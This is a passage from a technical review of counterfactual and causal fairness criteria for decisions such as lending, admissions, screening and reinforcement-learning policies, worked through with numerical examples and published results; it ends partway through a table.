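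Other researchers avoid the difficulty by studying perceived race. Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011 that experiments on discrimination should change what the decision-maker believes about a person's race, which is easy to do. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view in the field, but they question whether this approach captures discrimination and warn that courts may rely on such studies to accept or dismiss claims. Kusner and colleagues also mention perception, describing random names on CVs as an intervention on one aspect of race. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that people do not agree about what race is, so "perceived race" needs defining too.

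Weinberger objects more specifically that perceived race cannot replace race in the diagram, because an employer's perception of an applicant today cannot explain why the applicant has fewer qualifications. Weinberger suggests treating names as signals of race. Similarly, a researcher can test whether buyers pay more for a genuine painting by telling some of them that it is a forgery and seeing what they offer, without having to turn a forgery into an original. The test works because a painting's label ordinarily matches whether it is genuine.

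Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway used the same logic to study traffic stops. They compared the racial disparity in daytime stops with the disparity at night, when officers presumably could not see who was driving. A larger disparity by day would suggest that officers were acting on race.

Signals are harder to isolate when people meet face to face. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics restaged it with a man copying Hillary Clinton's words and gestures and a woman copying Donald Trump's. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original and wondered why he smiled so much. Their reaction may not show that Clinton was unharmed by being a woman, because people react differently to a smiling man and a smiling woman, so perhaps the actor should have smiled less. Weinberger concedes that once every gesture needs adjusting, the question of how Clinton would have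 fared as a man merges with the question of how male politicians fare in general.

Mossé and colleagues try to answer the modularity objection with an analogy. A bird trained to peck at anything red will peck at a crimson object. It pecks because the object is crimson and also because it is red, since red is a more general description of the same colour. Nobody would demand an experiment that stopped the object being red while keeping it crimson. They propose that race is likewise a general description of many particular facts about a person and their social position. On this view, changing race means changing some of those facts, so we should expect that the two cannot vary separately.

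This answers the objection that causal models of race are incoherent, but, as Mossé and colleagues acknowledge, someone still has to decide which facts to change. Changing the loan applicant's name adds nothing to the score, while changing everything since birth adds 17 points, so "the effect of group membership" has no single value until that choice is explicit. Kasirzadeh and Smart recommend that, before using any such test, designers answer a list of questions, including what they take race to be and what justifies keeping the rest of the person fixed.

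### What carries over into the other life?

The applicant keeps the same background factors $U_M$ and $U_Y$ in both worlds, but what belongs in them depends on when the group changes. If it changes at the moment of decision, the applicant's thrift, education and experience all carry over. If it changes at birth, thrift carries over only as far as growing up in the other group would also have produced it.

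The comparison is easier to make for sex than for race. A couple might have had a son instead of a daughter while their income, street and relatives stayed the same, but a child of another race would usually have had different parents. Kusner and colleagues say that if race is a protected attribute, the mother's race should be one as well, because it helps determine the child's. The actual and counterfactual histories then diverge at least a generation before the applicant was born, and the mother's schooling, wages and savings may differ too.

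A longer causal chain also makes the comparison harder to test, because many causal models fit the same data and each extra link adds another way they can differ. Suppose $U_M$ and $U_Y$ are mostly luck, such as meeting a helpful manager. The model assumes that the applicant's luck would have been the same in the other life. But someone who lived on a different street and worked for different people might have had different luck. If luck is drawn afresh, the applicant's expected $U_M$ and $U_Y$ in the other life are both zero.

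| When the applicant's group changes | Score with the same luck | Expected score with fresh luck |
|---|---|---|
| At the decision | 50 | 50 |
| After the job history, before the score | 55 | 52 |
| At birth | 67 | 58 |

The two columns agree at the shallowest depth and are 9 points apart at the deepest, where the bank's cutoff of 60 falls between them. Both versions predict exactly the same records for each group. They differ only in the correlation $\rho$ from Silva's counterexample, which the bank has to guess once for work history and again for the credit score. Adding a neighbourhood and a school to the model would require two more guesses.

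A similar problem arises over much shorter periods. Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2023), in *Counterfactuals for the Future*, consider a school deciding which pupils should get tutoring. Test results partly reflect factors the school cannot see, such as encouragement at home. If these factors stay the same from year to year, the school can infer them from this year's results and use them to predict how each pupil would do with tutoring next year. If they change a lot, the inference may be right about this year but a poor guide to next year. The deep comparison requires such factors to stay the same across two entire upbringings.

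Measurement errors also compound over long causal chains. Suppose that group affects neighbourhood, neighbourhood affects schooling and schooling affects income. In a linear model, the total effect along this chain is the product of these three effects. If each could be up to 20 percent smaller or larger than its estimate, the total could be anywhere from about half to 1.7 times the estimated size. More data would narrow that range but would not settle the question about luck.

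Philosophers often judge counterfactuals by looking at the possible worlds most similar to our own, which seems to favor the shallow comparison. Kasirzadeh and Smart recall a well-known difficulty with this approach. If President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war, even though a world in which the button failed would be much more similar to ours. Likewise, a life very different from the applicant's actual one may be what belonging to another group would have led to. Nobody can check the details of such a life, and that is a better reason for caution than how much it differs from the actual one.

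### When a deep comparison hides a need

Greater depth can also do harm even if the causal model is correct. Loftus gives the example of a social category whose members are more exposed to a health hazard. A prediction that is counterfactually fair from birth could hide that exposure from the people deciding on care.

Suppose a clinic offers lung screening to anyone whose risk of disease is at least 5 percent. A patient from group 1 grew up beside a smelter, because landlords elsewhere turned the family away, and has a risk of 8 percent. If the patient had belonged to group 0, the family would have lived somewhere cleaner and the risk would have been 3 percent. A score that removes every effect of group membership puts the risk at 3 percent, so the clinic does not offer screening even though the patient's actual risk is 8 percent. A path-specific rule that treats the effect through smelter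 exposure as legitimate keeps the risk at 8 percent, and the patient gets the screening.

In the loan example, declaring a variable legitimate let earlier discrimination count against the applicant, but here it lets the clinic respond to the damage. The effect differs because the scores are used for different purposes. Disadvantage lowers a credit score, so removing its effects makes an applicant more likely to get a loan, but it raises a medical risk score, so removing its effects makes a patient less likely to get care. Removing the effects of disadvantage can also make people less likely to get help wherever an agency gives priority to those at high risk, as in the Swiss employment service that Zezulka and Genin simulated.

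## Can a decision rule make future outcomes equal?

Suppose group membership shifts a person's outcome by the same amount whatever else happens. Making the same decision in the actual world and in the counterfactual world, where the person belongs to a different group, then leaves the gap in outcomes unchanged. A rule can close the gap only by treating the person differently in the two worlds. Zuo and colleagues designed a score that does this and meets their lookahead criterion, which requires a person's later status to have the same distribution in both worlds.

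### A score based on the other life

The score depends on the person's counterfactual outcome, written $\check{Y}$, which is the status they would have had in the other group:

$$\text{score} = h(U) + p_3 + p_2\check{Y} + p_1\check{Y}^2$$

The squared term closes the gap. The other terms make the score more accurate, and the designer can choose $p_2$, $p_3$ and the function $h$ freely.

The weight $p_1$ has to match the way people respond to the score. Zuo and colleagues assume that people raise each of their background factors by $\eta$ times the slope of the score with respect to that factor. The step size $\eta$ represents how much effort people can afford. In a linear model with features $X_i = \alpha_i U_i + \beta_i A$ and outcome $Y = \sum_i w_i X_i + \gamma U_Y$, the right weight is

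$$p_1 = \frac{T}{2}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{\eta\left(\sum_i w_i^2\alpha_i^2 + \gamma^2\right)}$$

The simplest case has one feature, with every coefficient and the step size equal to 1, so $X = U_X + A$ and $Y = X + U_Y$. Then $T = 0.5$ and $p_1 = 0.25$. Let $A$ be $-1$ or 1, and take someone whose two background factors sum to 2. Their status $Y$ is 1 in the world where $A = -1$ and 3 in the world where $A = 1$. Without the optional terms, the score is $0.25\check{Y}^2$, and its slope with respect to each background factor is $0.5\check{Y}$.

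| | If $A = -1$ | If $A = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Status now | 1 | 3 |
| Counterfactual outcome | 3 | 1 |
| Score | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Rise in each background factor | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Total gain | 3 | 1 |
| Later status | 4 | 4 |

In each world the person gains an amount equal to their counterfactual outcome, so both versions of the person end up at $1 + 3 = 4$. The optional terms would change both outcomes by the same amount.

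The score closes the gap because a square rises faster at 3 than at 1, which gives the worse-off version a stronger incentive. But the two versions get different scores, so the rule violates ordinary counterfactual fairness. Setting $p_2 = -1$ would make the two scores equal only for people whose two statuses add up to 4, so someone with statuses of 2 and 4 would still get different scores. A score computed from background factors alone would give both versions the same incentive and leave the gap at 2. In this model, equal futures therefore require unequal scores for at least some people.

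The gains in this model also come from the person's own effort. The worse-off version has to improve three times as much as the better-off one to reach the same status. If effort is tiring or expensive, the worse-off version bears a greater burden even though both end up equal in status.

### Training the score

Zuo and colleagues train the score in four steps.

1. Estimate the coefficients of the causal model from the data.
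2. For each person, draw many sets of background factors that fit their record, and calculate the counterfactual outcome for each set.
3. Calculate $p_1$ from the coefficients and the assumed step size.
4. Choose $p_2$, $p_3$ and $h$ so that the score predicts people's present status as accurately as possible.

They compared the result with an ordinary predictor and a counterfactually fair one, using synthetic data, the law-school survey and a set of loan applications. Sex was the protected attribute in the last two, and the loan model predicted loan size.

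| Data | Score | Squared error | Gap after response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Ordinary | 0.036 | 1.296 |
| | Counterfactually fair | 0.520 | 1.296 |
| | Lookahead | 0.064 | 0.000 |
| Law school | Ordinary | 0.393 | 0.026 |
| | Counterfactually fair | 0.496 | 0.026 |
| | Lookahead, half strength | 0.493 | 0.013 |
| | Lookahead | 0.529 | 0.000 |
| Loans | Ordinary | 13,520 | 11.75 |
| | Counterfactually fair | 25,960 | 11.79 |
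| | Lookahead, half strength | 26,460 | 5.90 |
| | Lookahead | 27,330 | 0.00 |

The lookahead score was much more accurate than the counterfactually fair one on the synthetic data because the counterfactual outcome and the background factors together reveal which group a person belongs to. In the small example, $Y = 2(U_X + U_Y) - \check{Y}$, so the optional terms could predict present status perfectly if the squared term were not there. A counterfactually fair score cannot reflect group membership. With two groups of equal size whose statuses differ by 1.296, that alone adds $(1.296/2)^2 \approx 0.42$ to the squared error, which is most of the 0.520.

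The advantage disappeared on the real data, where the full lookahead score had the largest error. In the law-school case there was also little to fix, since the gap was 0.026 on a grade scale from $-4$ to 4. The errors of the three fair scores there differed by less than the variation between runs.

The half-strength rows meet a relaxed criterion, under which the gap must shrink for everyone but need not disappear. In the linear model, any $p_1$ between 0 and $T$ satisfies it, and the remaining share of the gap is $|1 - 2p_1/T|$. Half strength means $p_1 = T/4$, which leaves half the gap. Zuo and colleagues also describe a path-specific version.

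In all these experiments, the simulated people responded exactly as assumed in the score's design, so the zeros in the last column confirm the algebra but are not evidence about how real borrowers or students would behave.

### What if people respond differently?

Suppose the designer of the score in the small example assumes a step size of 1 and is wrong.

| True step size | Later status if $A = -1$ | Later status if $A = 1$ |
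|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 |

If people respond half as strongly as expected, half the gap remains. If they respond twice as strongly as expected, the gap is as large as if the designer had done nothing, but with the other version ahead, and any stronger response makes it larger still.

The step size may also differ between the worlds. Disadvantage often leaves people with less time and money to improve their position. If the worse-off version of a person can respond only a third as strongly as the better-off version, both gain 1 and the gap stays at 2.

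Most of the guarantees are for linear models. For certain non-linear ones, Zuo and colleagues prove only that the gap shrinks, and predictions can become much less accurate. In one simulation, the lookahead score reduced the gap from 1.084 to 0.124, but its squared error was 5.298, compared with 0.329 for the counterfactually fair score and 0.012 for the ordinary score. The lookahead score did better in a model where $A$ multiplies the features, closing the gap with a smaller error than the counterfactually fair score (1.068 against 1.400).

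The criterion also covers only one step. After the first round of the small example, the person has a status of 4 in both worlds, but their background factors now add up to 5 in one and 3 in the other. Suppose the designer infers these factors from the new records and applies the same score again. The counterfactual outcomes are now $5 + 1 = 6$ and $3 - 1 = 2$, so the person gains 6 in the first world and 2 in the second, ending at 10 and 6. The rule removed a gap of 2 in the first round but has now created a gap of 4 in the opposite direction. To avoid this, the designer would have to track which gains the earlier score produced and treat both versions of the person as having a status of 4.

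### How much can a decision change?

The lookahead score can close a gap of any size, because the model puts no limit on how much people can improve. A person with a status of 1 and a counterfactual outcome of 101 would gain 101. Most real decisions are closer to a yes-or-no choice, and each option has a limited effect on the person. Bian and colleagues worked out when a rule for making such choices can equalise expected outcomes.

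Suppose the same person, in each of two worlds, has one expected outcome if the answer is no and another if it is yes. Within each world, the decision-maker can produce any expected outcome between those two by saying yes with a suitable probability. The decision-maker can therefore make the person's expected outcomes equal across the worlds if, and only if, the two worlds' ranges overlap.

Bian and colleagues state their conditions as two sets of inequalities, both of which require the ranges of results in the two worlds to overlap. The first set covers people for whom the same decision is better in both worlds. For them, the better result in the worse-off world must be at least as high as the worse result in the better-off world. The second set covers people for whom a different decision is better in each world. For them, the ranges overlap exactly when neither world has the higher result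 under both decisions. The conditions must be checked separately for each kind of person, since they may hold for one kind and not another.

Suppose a training course adds 2 units to a person's income.

| Gap without training | Range in one world | Range in the other | Smallest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 12 | 9 to 11 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 to 12 | 6 to 8 | 2 |

A decision rule can close a gap of 1, for instance by refusing the person a place in the better-off world and giving them a half chance of one in the worse-off one. Their expected income is then 10 in both worlds, though their actual income in the worse-off world is either 9 or 11. No rule can close a gap of 4, because a gap of 2 remains even if the person always gets a place in the worse-off world and never in the better-off one.

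Bian and colleagues prove that when neither group is ahead under both decisions, only one rule equalises decisions as well as outcomes, apart from trivial cases. In the earlier lottery example, the chance of a place has to be exactly 75 percent, so the managers cannot favour the applicants who would benefit most.

### Insurance and training data

Often no rule is fair in both ways, so Bian and colleagues look for a compromise. They first discard any rule if another is at least as fair in both ways and fairer in one. From the remaining rules, they choose the one that best serves the decision-maker's own goal. They tried this on the Belgian insurance records and the entrepreneurship programme.

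| Rule designed for | Insurer's return | Decision gap | Outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue only | −9.38 | 0.38 | 1.10 |
| Equal decisions | −10.40 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Equal outcomes | −10.23 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Both | −10.18 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

| Rule designed for | Share later in startups | Decision gap | Outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup work only | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Equal decisions | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
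| Equal outcomes | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Both | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Each gap is again an average squared difference between the two worlds. In the insurance data, the combined rule removed about three quarters of the outcome gap left by the equal-decisions rule, while keeping decisions almost equal. But combining the two aims added little, because the rule designed only for equal outcomes did nearly as well on every measure.

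The insurance result has a more basic problem. The decision under study was whether to put a customer in the high-risk class. The formula that generated the missing premiums includes the coverage plan, the rate of claims and the customer's sex, but not the risk class, so in these data the decision did not affect what the customer paid. The result illustrates the method but provides little evidence about what an insurer could achieve by classifying drivers differently.

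On the programme data, the combined rule was less fair than the equal-decisions rule by both measures, even though the method is meant to discard such rules. This probably happened because the method allows slack for estimation error. For 335 students, the formula Bian and colleagues give sets the slack at about 0.26, several times larger than the gaps. So the combined rule may have kept its higher startup rate partly because the method barely enforced fairness.

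The conflict in the programme data also depended on whether places were limited. Without a cap on admissions, the best rule for startup work was to admit everyone, which treats all applicants equally. When Bian and colleagues capped admissions at 179, the number the programme had admitted, the best rule treated men and women very differently.

### What do equal outcomes cost other people?

In the earlier example, the training course adds 2 units of income and the groups are 1 unit apart. If there are places for everyone, training everybody gives average incomes of 12 and 11. An outcome-fair rule would have to deny some people in the better-off group a place to bring their average down to 11. Philosophers call this levelling down because it doesn't help the worse-off group, and it is hard to defend when the places would otherwise stand empty.

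When places are scarce, a decision rule can equalize average incomes without lowering total income. Suppose the groups are the same size and half of all applicants can have a place. Equal chances give average incomes of 11 for the better-off group and 10 for the worse-off group. If the worse-off group instead gets a 75 percent chance and the better-off group 25 percent, both average 10.5. Total income stays the same because the worse-off group gains exactly what the better-off group loses. Whether that exchange is fair is a question about distribution that can't be settled by mathematics.

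Another drawback is reduced accuracy. In the small lookahead example, the person whose status is 1 gets a score of 2.25, and the person whose status is 3 gets 0.25. A lender who read these scores as forecasts of repayment would make bad loans. One answer is to use two numbers, one to forecast what will happen and another to decide who gets what. Silva suggests something similar for ordinary counterfactual fairness. A bank could use a factual forecast to screen out extreme cases, then rank the remaining applicants by their fair scores.

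### Can a fair rule be worse by everyone's standards?

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) raise a stronger objection to causal criteria in general, including ordinary counterfactual fairness. They consider a college with a limited number of places, run by people who all want more of their students to graduate. Some also want more students from an underrepresented group, and none of them objects to this, though they disagree about how much it matters. For almost every possible population of applicants, a counterfactually fair admissions rule is "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that there is another rule that fills no more places and that they would all prefer.

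In a simulation of 100,000 applicants, the best counterfactually fair rule was a lottery that gave everyone the same chance of admission, whatever their test score. This is because counterfactual fairness requires each kind of applicant's chance to equal the average chance they would have had in the other group, taken over all the test scores they might have got there. For the kind of applicant with the highest chance, this average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does. So if any score was possible, everyone in the other group must have the maximum chance too. The same argument in reverse then covers everyone in the first group.

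Nobody would choose the lottery. Suppose a college has 80 places and 100 applicants from each of two groups, one of them underrepresented. A lottery admits about 40 from each. If 60 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the underrepresented group would graduate, the college gets about 44 graduates. If it instead admits the 38 strongest applicants from the first group, of whom 80 percent graduate, and the 42 strongest from the underrepresented group, of whom 70 percent graduate, it gets about 60 graduates and more students from the underrepresented group.

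Adding another variable may not help much. If the college also knows applicants' ages, and age has no causal connection with race, a counterfactually fair rule can select by age but still cannot use test scores.

The lottery result doesn't apply if changing someone's group would shift their score by a fixed number of points. The college can then use a different cutoff for each group. So can the bank in the two-equation model, because group membership always lowers a score by ten points. Silva's $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's scores in the two worlds. The bank can use cutoffs if $\rho = 1$, but if scores follow a bell curve and $\rho$ is any lower, a rule based only on score and group has to be a lottery. Nilforoshan and colleagues think fixed shifts are rare in practice, because race affects different people's scores in different ways.

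"Everyone" here means everyone who judges the rule by graduation and diversity. It excludes some applicants, who would have won a place in the lottery but lose it under the alternative. It also excludes anyone who believes the college owes each applicant the same decision they would have got in another group, whatever this does to the totals. The theorem shows that following this principle sacrifices graduation or diversity, but it does not show that the principle is wrong.

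The result also concerns the final decision. Silva, writing about the criterion in general, treats it as a limit on the information that predictions may use. The college can then pursue other aims when it turns predictions into offers. It could, for example, reserve a minimum number of places for students from poorer backgrounds. This reply requires giving up the claim that the offers themselves are counterfactually fair.

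Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend writing the college's aims into what it maximises, for instance the chance of graduating plus a bonus for applicants from an underrepresented group. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) also focuses on the decision-maker's goals, and gives an example in which every rule that counterfactual fairness allows seems intuitively unfair. Building the aims into what the college maximises avoids the lottery, but someone still has to estimate the effects of each decision and decide how much weight to give each aim.

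The theorems do not cover the lookahead criterion or Bian and colleagues' outcome fairness, but the example of the training course with spare places shows that strictly requiring equal outcomes can have the same kind of drawback. Treating the gap as one aim among several is more flexible, since a planner can stop when closing it further would only hold people back. This approach can still be expensive. In Palit and colleagues' lending simulator, penalising the wealth gap nearly closed it but cut the lender's profit by about a third.

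### Using group membership to decide

A rule that equalises outcomes generally has to use each person's group membership. The insurer who corrects for the preference for red cars also uses race, but does so to make the same decision about a person in the actual and counterfactual worlds. Under the lookahead score, group membership makes those two decisions differ.

A rule that deliberately gives someone a different score because of their sex or race is open to legal challenge. It violates criteria that limit the effect of group membership on decisions, which Nilforoshan and colleagues describe as a way of formalising disparate treatment, the American legal concept that covers treating people differently because of their group. It would also fail the Supreme Court's test of changing one thing at a time. A public agency could reduce the risk by giving help according to need, such as a lack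 of transport or savings, but this closes the gap only to the extent that those needs explain it.

Another option is to keep the decisions equal and change what happens afterwards. Silva points out that refusing a risky applicant for their own good makes sense mainly because the applicant bears most of the loss if they fail. Governments or charities could share that loss, or offer banks tax incentives to do so. Universities could let students who struggle on a demanding course transfer quickly to one that suits them better.

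For the bank's applicant with $U = 15$, the gap in repayment between the two worlds was 28 percent of the loan. If a public fund paid that difference, the bank could lend in both worlds and get the same amount back, and the borrower would not carry the extra debt. The fund would still need to estimate how much of each borrower's shortfall was due to group membership, unless it covered every borrower's whole shortfall.

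## How can fairness be defined and checked across a sequence of decisions?

The lookahead score closed a gap in its first round and opened a larger one in its second, because people's records had changed in response to it. A definition of fairness for a whole sequence of decisions has to include such changes. Researchers do this by drawing the causal diagram once for each round and linking the copies. If $X_t$ stands for a person's features in round $t$ and $D_t$ for the decision, two rounds give

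$$A \to X_1 \to D_1, \qquad (X_1, D_1) \to X_2 \to D_2$$

with extra arrows from $A$ to each decision if the decision-maker uses it directly. In this diagram a refusal in round 1 can lower a credit score in round 2 and so lead to another refusal.

### Following the protected attribute through time

Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, measure long-term unfairness as the effect of $A$ on the decision in the final round, $T$. They count only a chosen set of routes, $\pi$, which run from $A$ through the person's features and earlier decisions:

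$$L = P(D_T = 1 \mid A \text{ set to } 1 \text{ along } \pi) - P(D_T = 1 \mid A \text{ set to } 0 \text{ along } \pi)$$

Here $A = 1$ marks the advantaged group. Short-term unfairness, $S_t$, is the effect of $A$ on the decision within round $t$, either directly or through a feature that the decision-maker has no good reason to use, such as a postcode that stands in for race. The designer then looks for the rule that makes the smallest total prediction error over all rounds, subject to

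$$L \le \tau_L \quad \text{and} \quad S_t \le \tau_S \text{ in every round}$$

where the two thresholds set how much unfairness is tolerable. As in other path-specific definitions, some routes are exempt. Hu and Zhang leave out features that a decision-maker can justify using and that change only for reasons outside the system.

A new rule would change the population, so old records cannot show what its long-term effect would be. Hu and Zhang get round this by repeating a cycle:

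1. Fit a rule to the existing records, with penalties for errors and for both kinds of unfairness.
2. Simulate how people's features would develop under that rule.
3. Fit the rule again, using the simulated features to calculate the unfairness penalties.
4. Repeat until the rule stops changing.

The cycle provably settles down if people's features respond weakly enough to the rule. The longer the sequence, the weaker the response has to be.

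They tested the method on 5,000 simulated loan applicants over five rounds.

| Rule | Accuracy, round 5 | Short-term unfairness, round 5 | Long-term unfairness, round 1 | Long-term unfairness, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.917 | 0.174 | 0.058 | 0.340 |
| Demographic parity | 0.725 | 0.232 | 0.180 | 0.481 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.814 | 0.020 | 0.080 | 0.352 |
| Hu and Zhang | 0.692 | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.002 |

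A second test started from Taiwanese credit card records and simulated three further rounds. Long-term unfairness ended at 0.003 with the constraints, compared with 0.433 without them. The constraints reduced accuracy from 0.816 to 0.687.

The low figures for long-term unfairness measure the lender's decisions, not applicants' finances. In the five-round simulation, one group's finances improve by 1.0 each round and the other's by 0.2, whatever the lender does, which alone moves the groups 3.2 units further apart by round 5. A lender that is not allowed to use group membership can give such groups equal decisions only by giving little weight to their finances or by deciding nearly every case the same way. This probably explains much of the lost accuracy.

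A counterfactually fair rule can also be unfair by Hu and Zhang's two measures. Under the bank's rule of adding ten points to the scores of group 1, the direct effect and the effect through the score cancel, but Hu and Zhang measure them separately, so the rule is unfair on both. Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, report a related finding from 2024 that forbidding any direct use of the protected attribute can hinder long-term fairness.

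Lear and Zhang compare what people gain over the whole sequence instead of the final decision. Their criterion, qualification gain parity, holds if people's qualifications would improve by the same total amount on average whichever group everyone belonged to. They split any difference into three parts: the immediate effect of the decisions, their delayed effect through later rounds, and a remainder that comes from the environment alone. The remainder corresponds to $c$ in the one-equation model of repeated lending.

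Equal gains do not close an existing gap. If one group starts at 40 and the other at 50, and both gain 10, the gains are equal but the groups are still 10 points apart.

### Counterfactual fairness for a learned policy

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing a decision in every round, so as to collect as much reward as possible over time. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, extended counterfactual fairness to such policies. Let $h_t$ be a person's history up to round $t$, including their group, their past features (called states), the past decisions about them and the past rewards. A policy is counterfactually fair if, in every round,

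$$P(D_{t,\,a'} = d \mid h_t) = P(D_{t,\,a} = d \mid h_t)$$

for every decision $d$ and every other value $a'$ of the attribute. $D_{t,\,a'}$ is the decision this person would get if they had belonged to group $a'$ all along, with the same background factors and the same past decisions.

A policy meets this condition if it depends only on the set of states the person would have had in each possible group, together with past decisions and rewards reconstructed in the same way. That set is the same whichever group the person actually belongs to. Wang and colleagues also prove that, if the environment works the same way in every round, the best policy of this kind needs only the current set of states.

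Nobody can observe the other states, so the method reconstructs them round by round. It first fits a model $\hat{\mu}$ that predicts the next state from the current state, the decision and the group. The state in the other world is then

$$\hat{s}_t(a') = s_t - \hat{\mu}(s_{t-1}, d_{t-1}, a) + \hat{\mu}(\hat{s}_{t-1}(a'), d_{t-1}, a')$$

The first two terms measure how much better or worse the person did than the model predicted. The last term is the model's prediction of what would have happened if the person had been in the other group, starting from the previous state in that counterfactual world. An ordinary learning algorithm can then train on the reconstructed data.

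Suppose a health service gives patients a weekly score for how well they are coping. Scores start at an average of 46 in group 1 and 50 in group 0. A call from a counsellor adds 6 points in group 1 and 10 in group 0, perhaps because patients in group 1 have less time to act on the advice. A patient from group 1 starts at 48, two points above average for that group, so their reconstructed score in group 0 is 52. After a call, they score 55, one point more than the predicted 54. Their reconstructed score in group 0 is then $52 + 10 + 1 = 63$.

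The service calls the patient whenever the average of the two scores is below 60. The average is 50 in week 1 and 59 in week 2, so the patient gets both calls in both worlds. After the second call, their luck is neutral.

| | Actual world (group 1) | Counterfactual world (group 0) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in week 1 | 48 | 52 | 4 |
| Decision | Call | Call | |
| Score in week 2 | 55 | 63 | 8 |
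| Decision | Call | Call | |
| Score in week 3 | 61 | 73 | 12 |

The policy is counterfactually fair at each step even though the gap triples, because the definition constrains decisions but not states or rewards. Wang and colleagues also reconstruct the rewards, but only to help the program find a policy that performs well. Lear and Zhang's criterion would detect the divergence, because the calls add 12 points in one world and 20 in the other.

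A simpler policy of calling every patient whose own score was below 60 would do better on outcomes here. This patient would get the second call in the actual world but not in the counterfactual one, and their scores in the two worlds would end at 61 and 63, only 2 points apart. That policy violates counterfactual fairness because it responds to need, and group membership affects need.

### Past decisions stay as they were

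The definition holds past decisions fixed even if they were discriminatory. Suppose a prejudiced lender refused an applicant last year but would have lent to them had they belonged to the other group, and the refusal lowered their credit score by 20 points. A new lender using this method would assume the same refusal in the counterfactual world, so it would correct for other effects of group membership but not for those 20 points. In effect, the definition treats past decisions as legitimate, as path-specific fairness can do with a job history.

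Wang and colleagues hold past decisions fixed because the past cannot be undone, and because letting those decisions vary would make today's fairness depend on how an earlier decision-maker chose. They also describe a stricter version, which requires the same decision in both worlds for every sequence of past decisions the person might have received. This version corrects for earlier unfair treatment, but the best achievable reward is lower. The choice between the two versions matters most when a new policy replaces an unfair one. If a fair policy without randomness has made every decision from the start, past decisions would have been the same in both worlds anyway.

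### What happened with real patients

The real data come from PowerED, a trial of telephone support for people at risk of harm from opioid medicines. Each week for 12 weeks, a learning program chose between a short recorded call, a longer one and a 20-minute conversation with a counsellor. Counsellors' time was scarce, and the program relied on patients' own reports of pain. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that Hispanic Americans report fewer pain conditions, partly for cultural reasons, so a program could wrongly infer that they needed less help.

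The researchers trained new policies on the records of 207 patients and estimated how often each policy would make a different decision if a patient had belonged to another group. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* later repeated this analysis with a new way of reconstructing states.

| Study and policy | Education | Age | Sex | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
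| 2025: uses the attribute | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 2025: leaves it out | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 2025: reconstructed states | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 2026: leaves it out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 2026: the 2025 method | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 2026: distribution mapping | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Wang and colleagues say that their method greatly improves fair access to counselling, and it does compared with a policy that uses the attribute. But the program in the actual trial had already left the attribute out, and the improvements over that approach are modest. In 2026, leaving out sex worked slightly better than either reconstruction method.

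The data also provide little evidence about how much reward is lost by requiring fairness. In the 2025 analysis, a policy that chose calls at random earned an estimated reward of about 56.6, and all the others earned about 57. The researchers tested each policy on a fifth of the patients, or roughly 41 people, a very small sample compared with those in the audit calculations for rearrest.

The two methods make different assumptions about how a person's luck in one world translates to the other. The 2025 method assumes luck adds the same number of points in both. Distribution mapping assumes a person keeps the same rank among people with the same past state and decision. Suppose a patient scores 10 points above average in a group with a standard deviation of 10, and the other group has a standard deviation of 5. If scores follow a bell curve, the 2025 method puts the patient 10 points above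 average in the other world, while distribution mapping puts them 5 points above.

Keeping the rank is the weaker assumption because it includes equal points as a special case, but Silva's counterexample still puts it in doubt. With $\rho = 0.5$ instead of 1, both methods would reconstruct the wrong patient, and the errors could build up over 12 weeks.

Both studies prove that unfairness shrinks as the estimates of the missing states and of the best policy improve. These guarantees depend on the assumptions about luck, so a large dataset cannot make up for a wrong assumption. In the 2026 PowerED comparison, the researchers also measured unfairness using states that distribution mapping itself had reconstructed, which may have favoured the new method.

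### Forecasting the effect before deployment

An agency can also ask how a new policy would change inequality, without first defining a fair decision. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (Zezulka and Genin, 2023) represents the introduction of a risk score as a new arrow in the causal diagram, from the score to the decision. Prospective fairness means comparing inequality in outcomes before the score is introduced with the inequality likely to follow.

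Their later study of Swiss jobseekers gives a formula for the forecast. Let $Y = 1$ if a person becomes long-term unemployed, and let $x$ be their characteristics and $d$ the programme they get. Then

$$P_{\text{after}}(Y = 1 \mid a) = \sum_{x,\,d} P_{\text{before}}(Y = 1 \mid a, x, d)\; P_{\text{before}}(x \mid a)\; P_{\text{after}}(d \mid a, x)$$

The first two terms come from old records, and the third comes from the proposed policy. Suppose that 60 percent of unemployed women are at high risk, and that training lowers these women's chance of long-term unemployment from 50 to 40 percent. If the agency trains half of the high-risk women instead of a tenth, their rate of long-term unemployment falls by 4 percentage points, and the rate among all unemployed women falls by 2.4 points.

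Zezulka and Genin applied the formula to 32,148 people, using risk scores with and without fairness constraints. The figures below are for the case where the agency helps those at highest risk first, as the Flemish employment service does, and gives each person the most effective programme that still has places.

| Places available | Risk score | Women long-term unemployed | Men long-term unemployed | Gap (points) |
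|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2003 | No constraint | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
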